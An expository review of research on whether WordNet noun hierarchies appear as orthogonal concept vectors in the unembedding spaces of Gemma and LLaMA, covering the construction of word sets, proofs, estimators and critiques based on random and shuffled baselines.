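Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from single words rather than large sets. They took nouns from WordNet, removed phrases, hyphenated words and anything with digits, and required each noun to match a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 17,566 nouns. To match words with senses, they used the counts that come with WordNet of how often each word occurs in each sense, and gave every word ℓ a score for every synset s it belongs to:

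monosemy(ℓ, s) = count(ℓ, s) / Σ<sub>s′</sub> count(ℓ, s′)

The sum covers all senses of the word, including verb and adjective senses. If a word occurs nine times as the name of an animal and three times in other senses, its score for the animal is 0.75. Each synset is then paired with its highest-scoring word. Ties go to the more frequent word, and synsets without a clear best word are dropped. This produced 11,735 synset-word pairs.

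The two procedures also treat the links differently. A synset with two parents is a problem for any test that subtracts a parent's vector from the child's, because the test needs a single parent. Park and colleagues used one of the parents. Nava and Wyart chose the parent farthest from the root, which for "dog" means "canine" rather than "domestic animal", and broke ties alphabetically. When a synset on the path had no eligible word, they contracted the path by attaching the synset below it to the nearest remaining ancestor. If "chordate" and "vertebrate" were missing, "mammal" would become a child of "animal". Park and colleagues contracted a path only when a parent had a single child. They merged the two because they would otherwise have almost the same words, and the difference between their vectors would be close to zero.

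| | Park and colleagues | Nava and Wyart |
|---|---|---|
| Words | nouns and verbs, with inflected and capitalised forms | nouns only, one form each |
| Ambiguous words | stay in every set they fall under | count for one synset only |
| Several parents | one of them | the one farthest from the root |
| Gaps in the hierarchy | an only child merges with its parent | missing synsets contract |
| What remains | 593 noun and 364 verb synsets | 11,735 noun synsets |

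Nava and Wyart's filter handles ambiguity better, but it changes only the labels, not the vectors. Even if "mouse" counts only as a rodent, the model's vector for "mouse" still reflects the word's use in training text about computers. The score also relies on counts from a small amount of text. In the version that Kaplan and Schubert examined, the counts came from fewer than 400,000 words of the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961, and half of WordNet's words never occurred there. Because the texts are that old, the counts also miss newer senses such as the computer mouse.

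Even a set of 11,735 synsets contains few deep, regular hierarchies. Nava and Wyart's mathematics assumes symmetrical trees, so for their main test they looked for trees in which every synset above the bottom level has exactly two children. They could build trees with three levels below the root (15 synsets) under only 21 roots, and trees with two levels (7 synsets) under 144. Researchers who want several levels therefore have to work with a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the vocabulary.

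### Faults in the hierarchy itself

Filtering a hierarchy's words doesn't correct its wrong links. Kaplan and Schubert checked 200 randomly chosen links, with one of them judging whether everything in the lower category belonged to the upper one. About 35% of the links failed. More than half of the failures connected an individual, such as Rosa Parks, to a class, and Miller and Hristea's tags later separated most of these links from the rest.

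The random sample consisted largely of medical terms and Latin species names, which matter little for a language model. So Kaplan and Schubert drew another 100 links, favouring common words and the upper levels, and each judged all of them. One accepted 74 and the other 77. Few of the rejected links involved individuals (1–3% of all 100 links), so the instance tags don't help much here. The two also disagreed about which links were wrong, with an agreement score of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reasonable guess is that about a quarter of the links a test relies on are doubtful, but people wouldn't agree on which ones.

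Many of the doubtful links are near the top, where the compilers needed very abstract categories to connect the rest. For example, Kaplan and Schubert couldn't work out what time, space, attribute, relation, amount and set, all listed under "abstraction", were supposed to have in common. This is a problem for the 50-word rule, which favours broad categories. Concepts with many single-token words are more likely to be vague than narrow ones such as "canine", which have clear meanings but few such words.

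The levels are also uneven. "Dog" is seven links below "animal" by one route and two by the other, and the seven include technical steps such as "placental" that most speakers never use. A link therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of meaning. This matters little for a test that only checks whether a child's words fall under its parent, but a test that compares distances in WordNet with distances in the model has to correct for it. Nava and Wyart's contraction removes some of the technical steps, but which ones it removes depends on which words happen to be single tokens, so a contracted link may stand for one original link or for five.

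Multiple parents are sometimes a mistake. "Eaglet" has the parents "eagle" and "young bird", and every eaglet is both. But "fibrous tissue" is listed under both "animal tissue" and "plant tissue", presumably because the compilers meant that it can be either. Kaplan and Schubert judged that 7 of 50 synsets with several parents had this kind of problem. Removing one parent doesn't fix it, because some fibrous tissue would still fall outside the other.

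Ontologists have looked for the causes of these faults. In *Sweetening WORDNET with DOLCE*, Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues (2003) checked the upper levels of the noun hierarchy against formal rules for taxonomies, and the first problem they listed was again the confusion of concepts with individuals. In earlier work, which Kaplan and Schubert discuss, the same group attributed the odd mixtures of siblings to a confusion between types and roles. An animal belongs to a type, such as "bird", for its whole life, whereas a person can take up or give up a role, such as "musician", and can combine it with being a father.

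Kaplan and Schubert weren't sure that this explained the mixtures, but they agreed that kinds tend to exclude each other and roles don't. They judged 175 of 250 random sibling pairs (70%) to be mutually exclusive. The other 30% are a problem for any test that contrasts siblings. For example, Park and colleagues contrasted "athlete" with "player", both children of "contestant" in WordNet. A professional footballer is both, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to move from one to the other. They also contrasted "mammal" with "reptile", which is a much better pair.

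WordNet covers only English, but the models tested with it are trained on many languages. In a test based on WordNet, "chien", the French word for "dog", counts as a non-animal word. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, many of them from other languages. If its vector for "animal" also responds to "chien", that counts as noise in the test, although it would be good evidence that the vector represents the concept rather than just a group of English words. Some strings also have different meanings in two languages, such as "pain", which is French for "bread".

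These tests assume that people's categories are the right ones to look for. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead grouped the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, by similarity, and then looked for what the members of each group had in common. Many of the groups made sense to people but matched no existing ontology, and some combined meaning with grammar or the form of the word. A model could represent such a group perfectly linearly and still do badly on the nearest WordNet category. So when a WordNet concept fails a test, the linear representation hypothesis may be wrong about that concept, or the model's categories may differ from WordNet's.

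## Testing whether WordNet categories form orthogonal vectors

Park and colleagues had to change their definition of a steering vector before they could test a category such as "animal". Their 2023 definition required that a steering vector not affect any concept that can vary independently of its target. The contrast between mammal and bird can't vary independently of "animal", because nothing is a bird without being an animal. The old definition therefore allowed an "animal" vector that also made mammals more likely than birds. Such a vector would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

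### When a vector counts as "animal"

The 2025 definition rules out such blends. Write h for the last hidden state and c<sub>W</sub> for the vector of a concept W, both in the whitened coordinates that turn the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product. The vector c<sub>W</sub> represents W linearly if, for every h and every α > 0,

P(W | h + α c<sub>W</sub>) > P(W | h)

P(Z | h + α c<sub>W</sub>) = P(Z | h)

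The second line has to hold for every concept Z that is causally separable from W, as before, and now also for every Z that is subordinate to W. When Z is a contrast between two categories, such as mammal against bird, adding the "animal" vector has to raise the probabilities of both in the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change.

A contrast is subordinate to a category if both of its sides lie inside that category. The contrast between parrot and eagle is subordinate to "animal", so the "animal" vector must not affect it. The contrast between dog and eagle isn't subordinate to the contrast between mammals and birds, because dogs are mammals and eagles are birds. The definition therefore allows a push from mammals towards birds to change the odds of "dog" against "eagle", as it should. Word-pair concepts such as male⇒female have nothing subordinate to them, so the new definition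 treats them the same way as the old one.

### Giving the vector a length

Any positive multiple of a vector that satisfies the definition satisfies it too, so the definition seems to fix only a direction. But it is strict enough to supply a natural length as well. The proof treats a pair of words as a contrast of its own. "Dog" against "cat" is subordinate to "animal", so adding the "animal" vector can't change the odds between the two words. The logarithm of those odds is h · (g(dog) − g(cat)), where g is the whitened unembedding vector, and therefore

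c<sub>animal</sub> · (g(dog) − g(cat)) = 0

This means that all animal words, such as "dog" and "cat", have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and all other words share a lower one. The dot product must be higher for animal words, or adding the vector wouldn't make them more likely. In their 2025 conference talk, Park and colleagues illustrated this with the text "I have a" and the possible next words "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog". If "tiger" had a larger dot product than "dog", adding the "animal" vector would also make "tiger" more likely relative to "dog".

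That leaves two values, one for all the animal words and one for everything else. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector has no effect on the model's probabilities, so we can move the origin until the lower value is zero. If u is the unit vector in the direction of the concept w, and Y(w) is its set of words, then

u · g(y) = b<sub>w</sub> if y is in Y(w), and 0 otherwise

for some positive number b<sub>w</sub>. Park and colleagues make this number the length of the concept vector, so that c<sub>w</sub> = b<sub>w</sub> u. A single origin has to work for all concepts at once, and they prove that one exists if there are as many linearly independent concept vectors as dimensions. In the experiments they use the average unembedding vector as the origin. This is a reasonable approximation, because most words lie outside any given category and should score about zero on it.

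An invented model with three dimensions and four words satisfies the theorem exactly. Its vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (1, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (1, −1, 0) for "bird".

| Token | Unembedding vector | Dot product with "animal" | Dot product with "mammal" | Dot product with "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| cat | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| heron | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
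| truck | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third dimension holds everything that the three categories don't cover, including the difference between a dog and a cat. The lengths of the vectors matter when we subtract one concept from another. "Mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". If we double the length of the "mammal" vector, the difference becomes (1, 2, 0), which is no longer at right angles to "animal".

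A real model is very unlikely to satisfy the theorem exactly. In Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional space, all the animal words would have to lie on one 2,047-dimensional hyperplane and all other tokens on a parallel one. Park and colleagues only expect a trained model's dot products to be close to b<sub>w</sub> for animal words and close to zero for other tokens, with a scatter that is small compared with b<sub>w</sub>.

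### Four right angles

Once concept vectors have lengths, the definition leads to hierarchical orthogonality, which has four parts.

| Orthogonal vectors | Example |
|---|---|
| A concept, and the step from it to a narrower concept | "animal", and "mammal" minus "animal" |
| A concept, and the contrast between two narrower concepts inside it | "animal", and "bird" minus "mammal" |
| A contrast, and another contrast inside one of its sides | "animal" minus "plant", and "bird" minus "mammal" |
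| Two successive steps down the hierarchy | "animal" minus "organism", and "mammal" minus "animal" |

For the right angle between "animal" and the step to "mammal", the proof looks at what adding that step would do to each group of words. The dot product of c<sub>mammal</sub> − c<sub>animal</sub> with a word's vector is

- b²<sub>mammal</sub> − b²<sub>animal</sub> if the word is a mammal,
- −b²<sub>animal</sub> if it is some other animal,
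- 0 if it isn't an animal.

In the toy model these numbers are 1 for "dog", −1 for "heron" and 0 for "truck". Adding the step to a hidden state therefore makes mammals more likely relative to other animals, without changing the odds within each group. This makes the step a concept vector for the contrast between other animals and mammals. The contrast is subordinate to "animal", so the "animal" vector can't affect it. Under the causal inner product, the vectors of two concepts are orthogonal when moving along one doesn't affect the other concept, so the step is orthogonal to the "animal" vector.

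The proof's weak point is its last step, from words to concept vectors. The definition alone implies only that the "animal" vector is at right angles to differences between words, such as g(dog) − g(heron). Extending this to concept vectors requires coordinates in which the vector for reading a concept and the vector for steering it coincide. The causal inner product provides them for concepts that vary independently of each other, but here Park and colleagues rely on it for concepts that don't. If the vectors aren't at right angles, it could therefore be because the model doesn't represent the hierarchy in this way, or because whitening gave the wrong coordinates.

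The other three parts need little more. If the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "bird" are both at right angles to "animal", so is the difference between them. Neither mammals nor birds are plants, so the "plant" vector must leave the contrast between them alone just as the "animal" vector does, and so must "animal" minus "plant". The fourth part comes from Pythagoras' theorem. A right angle between "animal" and the step to "mammal" means that

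‖c<sub>mammal</sub>‖² = ‖c<sub>animal</sub>‖² + ‖c<sub>mammal</sub> − c<sub>animal</sub>‖²

and the same holds for "organism" and "animal", and for "organism" and "mammal". Combining the three equations shows that the squared lengths of the two steps add up to the squared length of the direct step from "organism" to "mammal", so the two steps meet at a right angle. The equation also implies that concept vectors get longer further down the hierarchy.

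### Categories as shapes

Some concepts have more than two values, such as the kind of animal a word refers to. Park and colleagues represent a concept like {mammal, bird, fish} as a polytope, the general term for flat-sided shapes such as triangles and pyramids. The vectors of the concept's values are the corners, and the polytope includes everything between them. Any set of vectors has a polytope, so this by itself is hardly a claim about language models. Park and colleagues point out that their definition also covers unrelated values such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

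They make a stronger claim about values that exclude each other. If some hidden state can produce any desired mix of probabilities among those values, the polytope must be a simplex, a shape in which no corner lies in the flat space through the other corners. With three values it is a triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" all lay on one line, moving the hidden state along that line to make "fish" more likely would also change the odds of "mammal" against "bird". With a triangle, the hidden state can move towards "fish" at right angles to the side between "mammal" and "bird", which leaves those odds unchanged.

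Every side of the triangle is a contrast between two kinds of animals, so the whole triangle is at right angles to the "animal" vector. It is also at right angles to the line between "animal" and "plant". Each branching of the hierarchy therefore has its own dimensions, a structure mathematicians call a direct sum.

The prediction that vectors form a simplex is easy to satisfy in 2,048 dimensions, because three vectors form a triangle unless they lie exactly on a line. Park and colleagues' diagrams of Gemma-2B show a more specific pattern, in which the words for mammals, birds and fish gather near three separate corners of a triangle at right angles to "animal". But the same words determined where the corners were, so the diagrams illustrate the theory without testing it on new words. The first version of the paper, from June 2024, presented simplices as a main result, but the published version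 treats polytopes as the general case and moves the argument about simplices to an appendix.

### Estimating a vector from a few dozen words

The simplest estimate of a concept vector is the average vector of the concept's words. Park and colleagues use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within them. Their theorem calls for a direction on which all the category's words have nearly the same score, and a plain average ignores how much the words vary. If m<sub>w</sub> is the average whitened vector of the words in Y(w) and Σ<sub>w</sub> is their covariance matrix, the estimate is

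d<sub>w</sub> = Σ<sub>w</sub><sup>−1</sup> m<sub>w</sub> / ‖Σ<sub>w</sub><sup>−1</sup> m<sub>w</sub>‖

c<sub>w</sub> = (d<sub>w</sub> · m<sub>w</sub>) d<sub>w</sub>

The first formula gives the direction. It multiplies the words' average by the inverse covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which the words vary more. For example, if a category's words average 1 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, the plain average weights both coordinates equally. The estimator gives the second 25 times as much weight, because the variances are 1 and 0.04. The second formula sets the length to the words' average score along that direction, which is the estimate of b<sub>w</sub>. Neither formula includes the rest of the vocabulary, because centring has already put its average close to zero.

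The covariance matrix is the hard part to estimate because each synset has far fewer words than the space has dimensions. The smallest synsets have only 35 words left for estimation, and 35 vectors vary in at most 34 directions around their average. The measured variance in the other 2,014 dimensions of Gemma-2B's space is exactly zero, but only because there are too few words to show any variation there. A matrix with zero variances has no inverse.

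Park and colleagues deal with this by shrinkage, using a method that Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004. It mixes the measured covariance matrix S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ<sub>w</sub> = (1 − ρ) S + ρ s I

Here s is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and the method computes the mixing weight ρ from the data. No direction now has zero variance, so the inverse exists. If ρ were 1, the estimated direction would match the plain average, and if it were 0, the estimator would use the measured covariances unchanged. Park and colleagues note that their estimates resemble the plain averages, but scores along the plain averages had a larger spread for both training and held-out words.

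### Held-out words

To test whether concept vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each noun synset from 70% of its words and scored the other 30% on it. The score of a word y is

g(y) · c<sub>w</sub> / ‖c<sub>w</sub>‖²

which should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for all other words. For the training words the average is 1 automatically, because the estimator sets the length of the vector to their average. Only the scores of the held-out words are evidence.

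On Gemma-2B, the held-out words of most of the 593 noun synsets averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also averaged about 0, so the estimator alone doesn't produce the result. Results were similar for the 364 verb synsets and for the nouns on LLaMA-3-8B, another small open model from 2024.

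The published plots also show the standard deviation of the word scores in each category. In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues drew error bars for the uncertainty of each average, which shrinks as a category gets more words, even if their scores vary widely. The standard deviation is the right quantity for testing the theorem, because the theorem predicts the same score for every word in a category.

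It is less clear whether the vectors separate a category from its neighbours. Few of the random words in the test are birds, so a "mammal" vector could give birds a score of 0.5 and still pass. The theorem requires a score of 0 for birds, just as it does for trucks. A stricter test would separately score each category's siblings, which WordNet lists.

### Similar categories, similar vectors

Park and colleagues next compared the concept vectors with each other. They measured the shortest path between every two noun synsets in WordNet, counting links in either direction, and set a heatmap of these distances beside one of the vectors' cosine similarities. The heatmaps look alike, and similarity is high between parents and children and between siblings. A close-up of the synsets under "animal" shows the same pattern for 15 concepts, including "bird", "reptile", "carnivore", "young" and "odd-toed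 ungulate". The comparison is visual, so it doesn't measure how closely similarity follows distance overall.

The theory doesn't predict the similarity between siblings, although they argue that it does. They reason that "mammal" and "bird" are each "animal" plus an orthogonal part, so the two vectors share a large component. In the toy model, "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, −1, 0), which fits that description, but the two vectors are orthogonal. The shared part contributes 1 to their dot product, and the added parts, which point in opposite directions, contribute −1.

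This cancellation is hard to avoid in the exact theory. Birds should score zero on the "mammal" vector, so if the "bird" vector is close to the average bird word, it should be nearly orthogonal to "mammal" too. The similarity that Park and colleagues found suggests that bird words score above zero on the "mammal" vector, and that the model represents the two categories as related and less strictly separate than the definition requires. This makes sense for a language model, since texts use many of the same words about birds and mammals. The similarity is evidence that the vectors reflect meaning, but it also counts against the exact form of the theory.

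### Right angles in the models

The main prediction is that the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child is zero. On Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues found cosines close to zero across the noun hierarchy, both when they estimated the vectors from all the words and when they drew a separate 70% of the words for each synset. The cosines between successive steps, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, were also close to zero. The verb hierarchy and LLaMA-3-8B showed the same pattern.

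The orthogonality depends on the choice of coordinates, as the proof suggests. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines between parents and steps were no longer close to zero.

A cosine of zero here means something quite specific. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to "animal" exactly when

c<sub>animal</sub> · c<sub>mammal</sub> / ‖c<sub>animal</sub>‖² = 1

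The left side is the score from the held-out test, with the "mammal" vector in place of a word. Since the estimated "mammal" vector is close to the average of the mammal words, the right angle means little more than that mammals score about 1 on the "animal" vector, as animals in general do. The two tests therefore overlap heavily, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two independent tests. The overlap also means that the right angles might arise merely because every mammal word is in the "animal" set, a question Park and colleagues tried to settle with random parents and shuffled vectors. Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchical geometry is "real and robust" but argue that it can arise without exactly orthogonal concept directions.

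### Pushing from plants to animals

The published version adds an intervention in which Park and colleagues took the vector from one broad category to another, such as "animal" minus "plant", scaled it to length one and added it to the hidden state. They measured how much this changed the log odds between words on the two sides of the contrast. They also measured the change for a narrower contrast within one side, such as mammal against reptile, where the theory predicts no change. The averages and standard deviations are calculated over all pairs of words with one word from each side. The last column shows the average change in log odds as a multiplier on the odds.

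| Vector added | Contrast measured | Average change in log odds | Standard deviation | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | plant → animal | 5.13 | 1.17 | 170 |
| plant → animal | mammal → reptile | −0.06 | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| fluid → solid | fluid → solid | 9.83 | 1.11 | 19,000 |
| fluid → solid | crystal → food | 0.38 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| scientist → contestant | scientist → contestant | 14.42 | 0.95 | 1.8 million |
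| scientist → contestant | athlete → player | −0.15 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

On average, each push has a large effect on its own contrast and almost none on the narrower one. But the definition requires zero change for every pair of words, and a standard deviation of 1.22 is substantial. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the mammal-reptile pairs had their odds multiplied or divided by more than three. The "animal" push favours some mammals over some reptiles and does the reverse for others, and these effects cancel in the average. The average for athletes and players is small partly because the two categories share words. The average counts each pair of shared words in both orders, so their changes cancel exactly whatever the model does.

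Concept vectors get longer further down the hierarchy, which widens the gap between two narrow categories. The large effect for scientists and contestants therefore probably doesn't mean that the model represents them more clearly than plants and animals.

A bigger reservation is that nothing in the table depends on the model reading any text. For two words y₀ and y₁ and an added vector v, the change in log odds is

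(h + v) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) − h · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The hidden state h cancels, as Park and colleagues point out, so one can compute the whole table from the unembedding vectors without running the model. They also fitted the concept vectors for this table to all the words, with none held out, so the large numbers partly measure how well the estimator separated the words it was fitted to. The small numbers are more informative, because the estimator was not set up to leave mammals and reptiles unaffected. Still, this is a consistency check on the geometry of the last layer, and it doesn't show that the model uses its "animal" vector.

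### Last layer, single tokens

The whitening method works only for the last layer, and Park and colleagues describe the geometry of earlier layers as an important open question. The unembedding vectors are the same for every text, so the test can show that a model's vocabulary is arranged hierarchically, but not what the model represents when it processes a particular sentence about a dog.

The method also covers only concepts whose members are single tokens, which excludes most people and places. Sakata and colleagues give the example of Babe Ruth, a member of the category "baseball player" whose name takes several tokens and so has no unembedding vector of its own.

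Park and colleagues suggest applying the result to sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of simpler features. Researchers often hope to find separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", but an autoencoder may struggle to tell these vectors apart if they share a large component. They suggest looking instead for "animal" and for the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "bird", which should separate more cleanly. However, much of the work on sparse autoencoders is on earlier layers, where this whitening method doesn't provide the coordinates in which the steps are orthogonal.

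## What random and shuffled categories show

Right angles are evidence about meaning only if meaningless categories don't also produce them. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a short blog post, tested this by running the code from the first version of the hierarchy paper by Park and colleagues on emotion words and on lists of unrelated words. The plots looked much like the ones for animals. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, added an untrained model and two mathematical arguments, and concluded that the right angles and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Park agreed that the first version lacked baselines and added several, which settle part of the dispute.

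### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

ChatGPT generated the emotion lists, which covered joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The nonsense lists had five categories of roughly a hundred words each, and one category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". In a third comparison, Golechha and colleagues kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones before whitening. The emotion words reproduced the right angles. The nonsense words and the untrained vectors reproduced both the right angles and the polytopes.

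The critics were especially suspicious of the result for joy and sadness. They plotted joy words in the plane of two vectors, one for "sadness" and one for emotions in general, and the words were scattered around zero on the sadness axis. They had expected negative values because the two emotions are opposites. They also objected that if opposites are orthogonal, subtracting the "sadness" vector won't steer a model towards joy.

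Kiho Park replied that the critics had misread the projection. The plot used no estimate of the "joy" vector, so it couldn't show the angle between "joy" and "sadness". Park estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists and got a cosine of 0.22 between them. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference "sadness" minus "joy" was 0.68. Both are far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's space. But the plot was more informative than the reply suggests, because the average joy word should lie close to the "joy" vector. Park's two cosines imply that joy words score about a fifth as high on the "sadness" vector as sadness words do, and a score that low would be easy to miss in a scatter plot.

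A positive cosine doesn't fit the critics' expectation either, but it makes sense because joy and sadness are both emotions and people write about them in similar sentences. In the theory of Park and colleagues, joy words should score zero on the "sadness" vector, not below zero, and one would steer from sadness to joy by adding the difference between the two vectors. The emotion plot is therefore weak evidence against the theory. The nonsense words and the untrained vectors are a bigger problem because their plots look right even though the vectors have no relevant meaning.

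### Bleggs and rubes

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* uses an invented vocabulary to explain how nonsense categories can pass the tests. Its example is a model with six tokens, "a" to "f", and at least six dimensions. Whitening can make the six token vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever they were before. The paper calls "a", "b" and "c" "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", then divides the bleggs into a "lant" ("a"), a "nant" ("b") and a "blip" ("c").

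Let each concept vector be the average of the concept's words, which is close to what the estimator of Park and colleagues computes. In the first three coordinates (the others are zero), "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0). The step from "blegg" to "lant" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and

(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) · (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) = 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0

The other right angles also appear. "Nant" minus "lant" is (−1, 1, 0), which is orthogonal both to "blegg" and to "blegg" minus "rube".

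The result doesn't depend on the number of words. If a parent has n words and its child has m of them, the dot product of the two averages is m · (1/m) · (1/n) = 1/n. The parent's dot product with itself is also 1/n, so the step from parent to child is always orthogonal to the parent. The right angle comes from the rule that every word for the child is also a word for the parent. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation in their published version. Their example is a child consisting of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", whose parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

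In a comment below *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a reader asked why anyone would expect the nonsense plot to look different, since the words in "random 1" also go into the average over all the random categories, just as the mammal words go into the average for animals in the original plot. As far as the reader could tell from the code, the program also draws the vertical axis as the part of the "mammal" vector that is orthogonal to "animal", so the axes are perpendicular whatever the data. The theory's actual prediction is that the tip of the "mammal" arrow lies directly above the tip of the "animal" arrow, and this results from counting the mammal words in both averages.

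The whitening argument is weaker for a real model like Gemma-2B, which has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues respond that random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening might often leave most token vectors nearly orthogonal too. They add that the definition of a causal inner product requires causally separable concepts to be orthogonal but allows other concepts to be orthogonal as well.

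The vectors for two tokens picked at random are probably close to orthogonal, but held-out words show that this can't be true of words in the same category. If all word vectors were orthogonal, a mammal word left out of the estimate would score zero on the "mammal" vector. For most categories, held-out words in Gemma average close to 1 on their own category's vector.

When word vectors are correlated, the way category vectors are computed no longer guarantees that the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent's vector. Suppose a parent category has two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the child contains only the second. The parent's vector is the average, (1.5, 0), and the step to the child is (0.5, 0), which is parallel to it. So the calculation alone doesn't guarantee the near-zero cosines in Gemma. But meaningless vectors produce them too, so they aren't evidence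 for a semantic hierarchy.

### Shapes in high dimensions

The critics argue that a vector can easily lie outside a polytope's convex hull, the region that its corners enclose. A triangle is flat, so it has no volume in three dimensions. Similarly, a polytope with 2,048 or fewer corners has no volume in 2,048 dimensions, so a random vector has practically no chance of falling inside it. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi to show that a random vector would be likely to fall inside only with an enormous number of categories. It is therefore no discovery that "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are separate corners of a shape, or that other concepts lie outside it.

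If word vectors are orthogonal, the words for each category gather near its corner even when the categories are random. Suppose "random 1" has 100 words, each with a vector of length 1, and the category's vector is their average. Each word's dot product with the category's vector is 1/100, which is also that vector's squared length, so every word on the list scores exactly 1 and every other word scores 0. Random categories therefore satisfy the theorem about equal scores better than any real category does.

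This works only for words that went into the average. A 101st word, assigned to the list but left out of the average, would score 0. The diagrams by Park and colleagues contain no such words, so this criticism applies to them, but not to the held-out test, which shuffled vectors fail.

### Random parents

For one of the new baselines, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen WordNet concept. They reasoned that if all vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, the vector from a random parent to the child should also be orthogonal to the random parent. But the cosines between the two were far from zero.

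However, the step contains the random parent with a minus sign, so it would be surprising if the two were orthogonal. Write c for the child's vector and r for the random parent's. Then

r · (c − r) = r · c − ‖r‖²

If the two concepts are unrelated, the first term is about zero and the second isn't, so the cosine is roughly −‖r‖ / √(‖c‖² + ‖r‖²). With orthogonal word vectors of length one, a child category of 100 words has a squared length of 1/100, and an unrelated parent category of 200 words has a squared length of 1/200. The cosine is then −1/√3, or about −0.58, by arithmetic alone. Lee and colleagues make this objection in their survey, saying that the contrast largely reduces to the random vector having a nonzero length.

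*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* explained the right angles by noting that independent random vectors are almost orthogonal. The baseline shows that this explanation fails, because a parent vector and the step from it to a child vector aren't independent. But the baseline doesn't affect the blegg argument, which relies on the child category's words also belonging to the parent category.

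### Separate samples for parent and child

Park and colleagues tested the blegg argument in two steps. First they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens but kept the nested word lists. "Dog" might now have the vector for "France", but it still counted as both a mammal and an animal. The cosines stayed close to zero, as expected if the nesting produces them. Then they broke the nesting by drawing a random 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that a word could enter the estimate for "mammal" without entering the one for "animal".

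With orthogonal word vectors of length one, we can calculate what this should do to a parent of 200 words and a child of 100:

1. The parent's sample has 140 words and the child's has 70.
2. Each of the child's 70 words has a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample, so about 49 words are in both.
3. The dot product of the two averages is 49/(70 × 140) = 0.7/140, while the parent's dot product with itself is 1/140. The step's dot product with the parent is therefore −0.3/140.
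4. The squared length of the step is 1/70 + 1/140 − 2 × 0.7/140 = 1.6/140.
5. The cosine is −0.3/√1.6, or about −0.24.

Park and colleagues report a cosine of about −0.2 for shuffled vectors and call it highly nontrivial in so many dimensions. The missing overlap can account for nearly all of that value. The real vectors are more interesting because their cosines stayed close to zero even though they lost the same overlap.

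| Estimate | Orthogonal word vectors | Gemma, shuffled | Gemma, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parent, all words | 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| True parent, separate 70% samples | −0.24 | about −0.2 | close to 0 |
| Random parent | −0.58 | not reported | far from 0 |

Successive steps down the hierarchy behave the same way. If "organism" has 400 words, "animal" 200 and "mammal" 100, orthogonal word vectors give a cosine of zero between the two steps when the estimates use all the words, and about −0.27 when they use separate samples. Park and colleagues found that the shuffled vectors gave much lower cosines with separate samples, while the cosines for the real vectors again stayed close to zero.

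The control is less useful when a child category is much smaller than its parent. If the child has 50 of the parent's 5,000 words, the same calculation gives a cosine of −0.03 for shuffled vectors, which is hard to distinguish from a real result near zero. The evidence therefore comes mainly from children that contain a large share of their parent's words. WordNet has many concepts with few words, so breaking the results down by relative size would help.

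### What the surviving right angles mean

The near-zero cosines don't establish Park and colleagues' conclusion that the real vectors encode the hierarchy, because a simpler property would also keep the cosines near zero. Suppose every animal word has a vector made of two orthogonal parts, one that all animal words share and one of its own. If the shared part has a squared length of 0.1 and the word's own part has a squared length of 1, two animal words have a cosine of only 0.09.

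Subtracting the parent from the child cancels the shared part, so the step and its dot product with the parent don't change. But averaging shrinks the words' own parts and leaves the shared part intact, so the parent's squared length rises from 1/140 to 0.1 + 1/140. The cosine therefore shrinks in size from −0.24 to −0.06. A fairly weak resemblance among animal words is enough to remove most of the effect.

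The child in this calculation could be an arbitrary set, such as the animals whose names come first in the alphabet. The split-sample control therefore shows that the words for a concept have something in common, but not that "mammal" is a meaningful subdivision of "animal". A more direct test would be to repeat the measurement with a sham child for each real one, meaning an equally large random set of words from the same parent. If the sham children also had cosines near zero, the right angle would be evidence for the parent category only.

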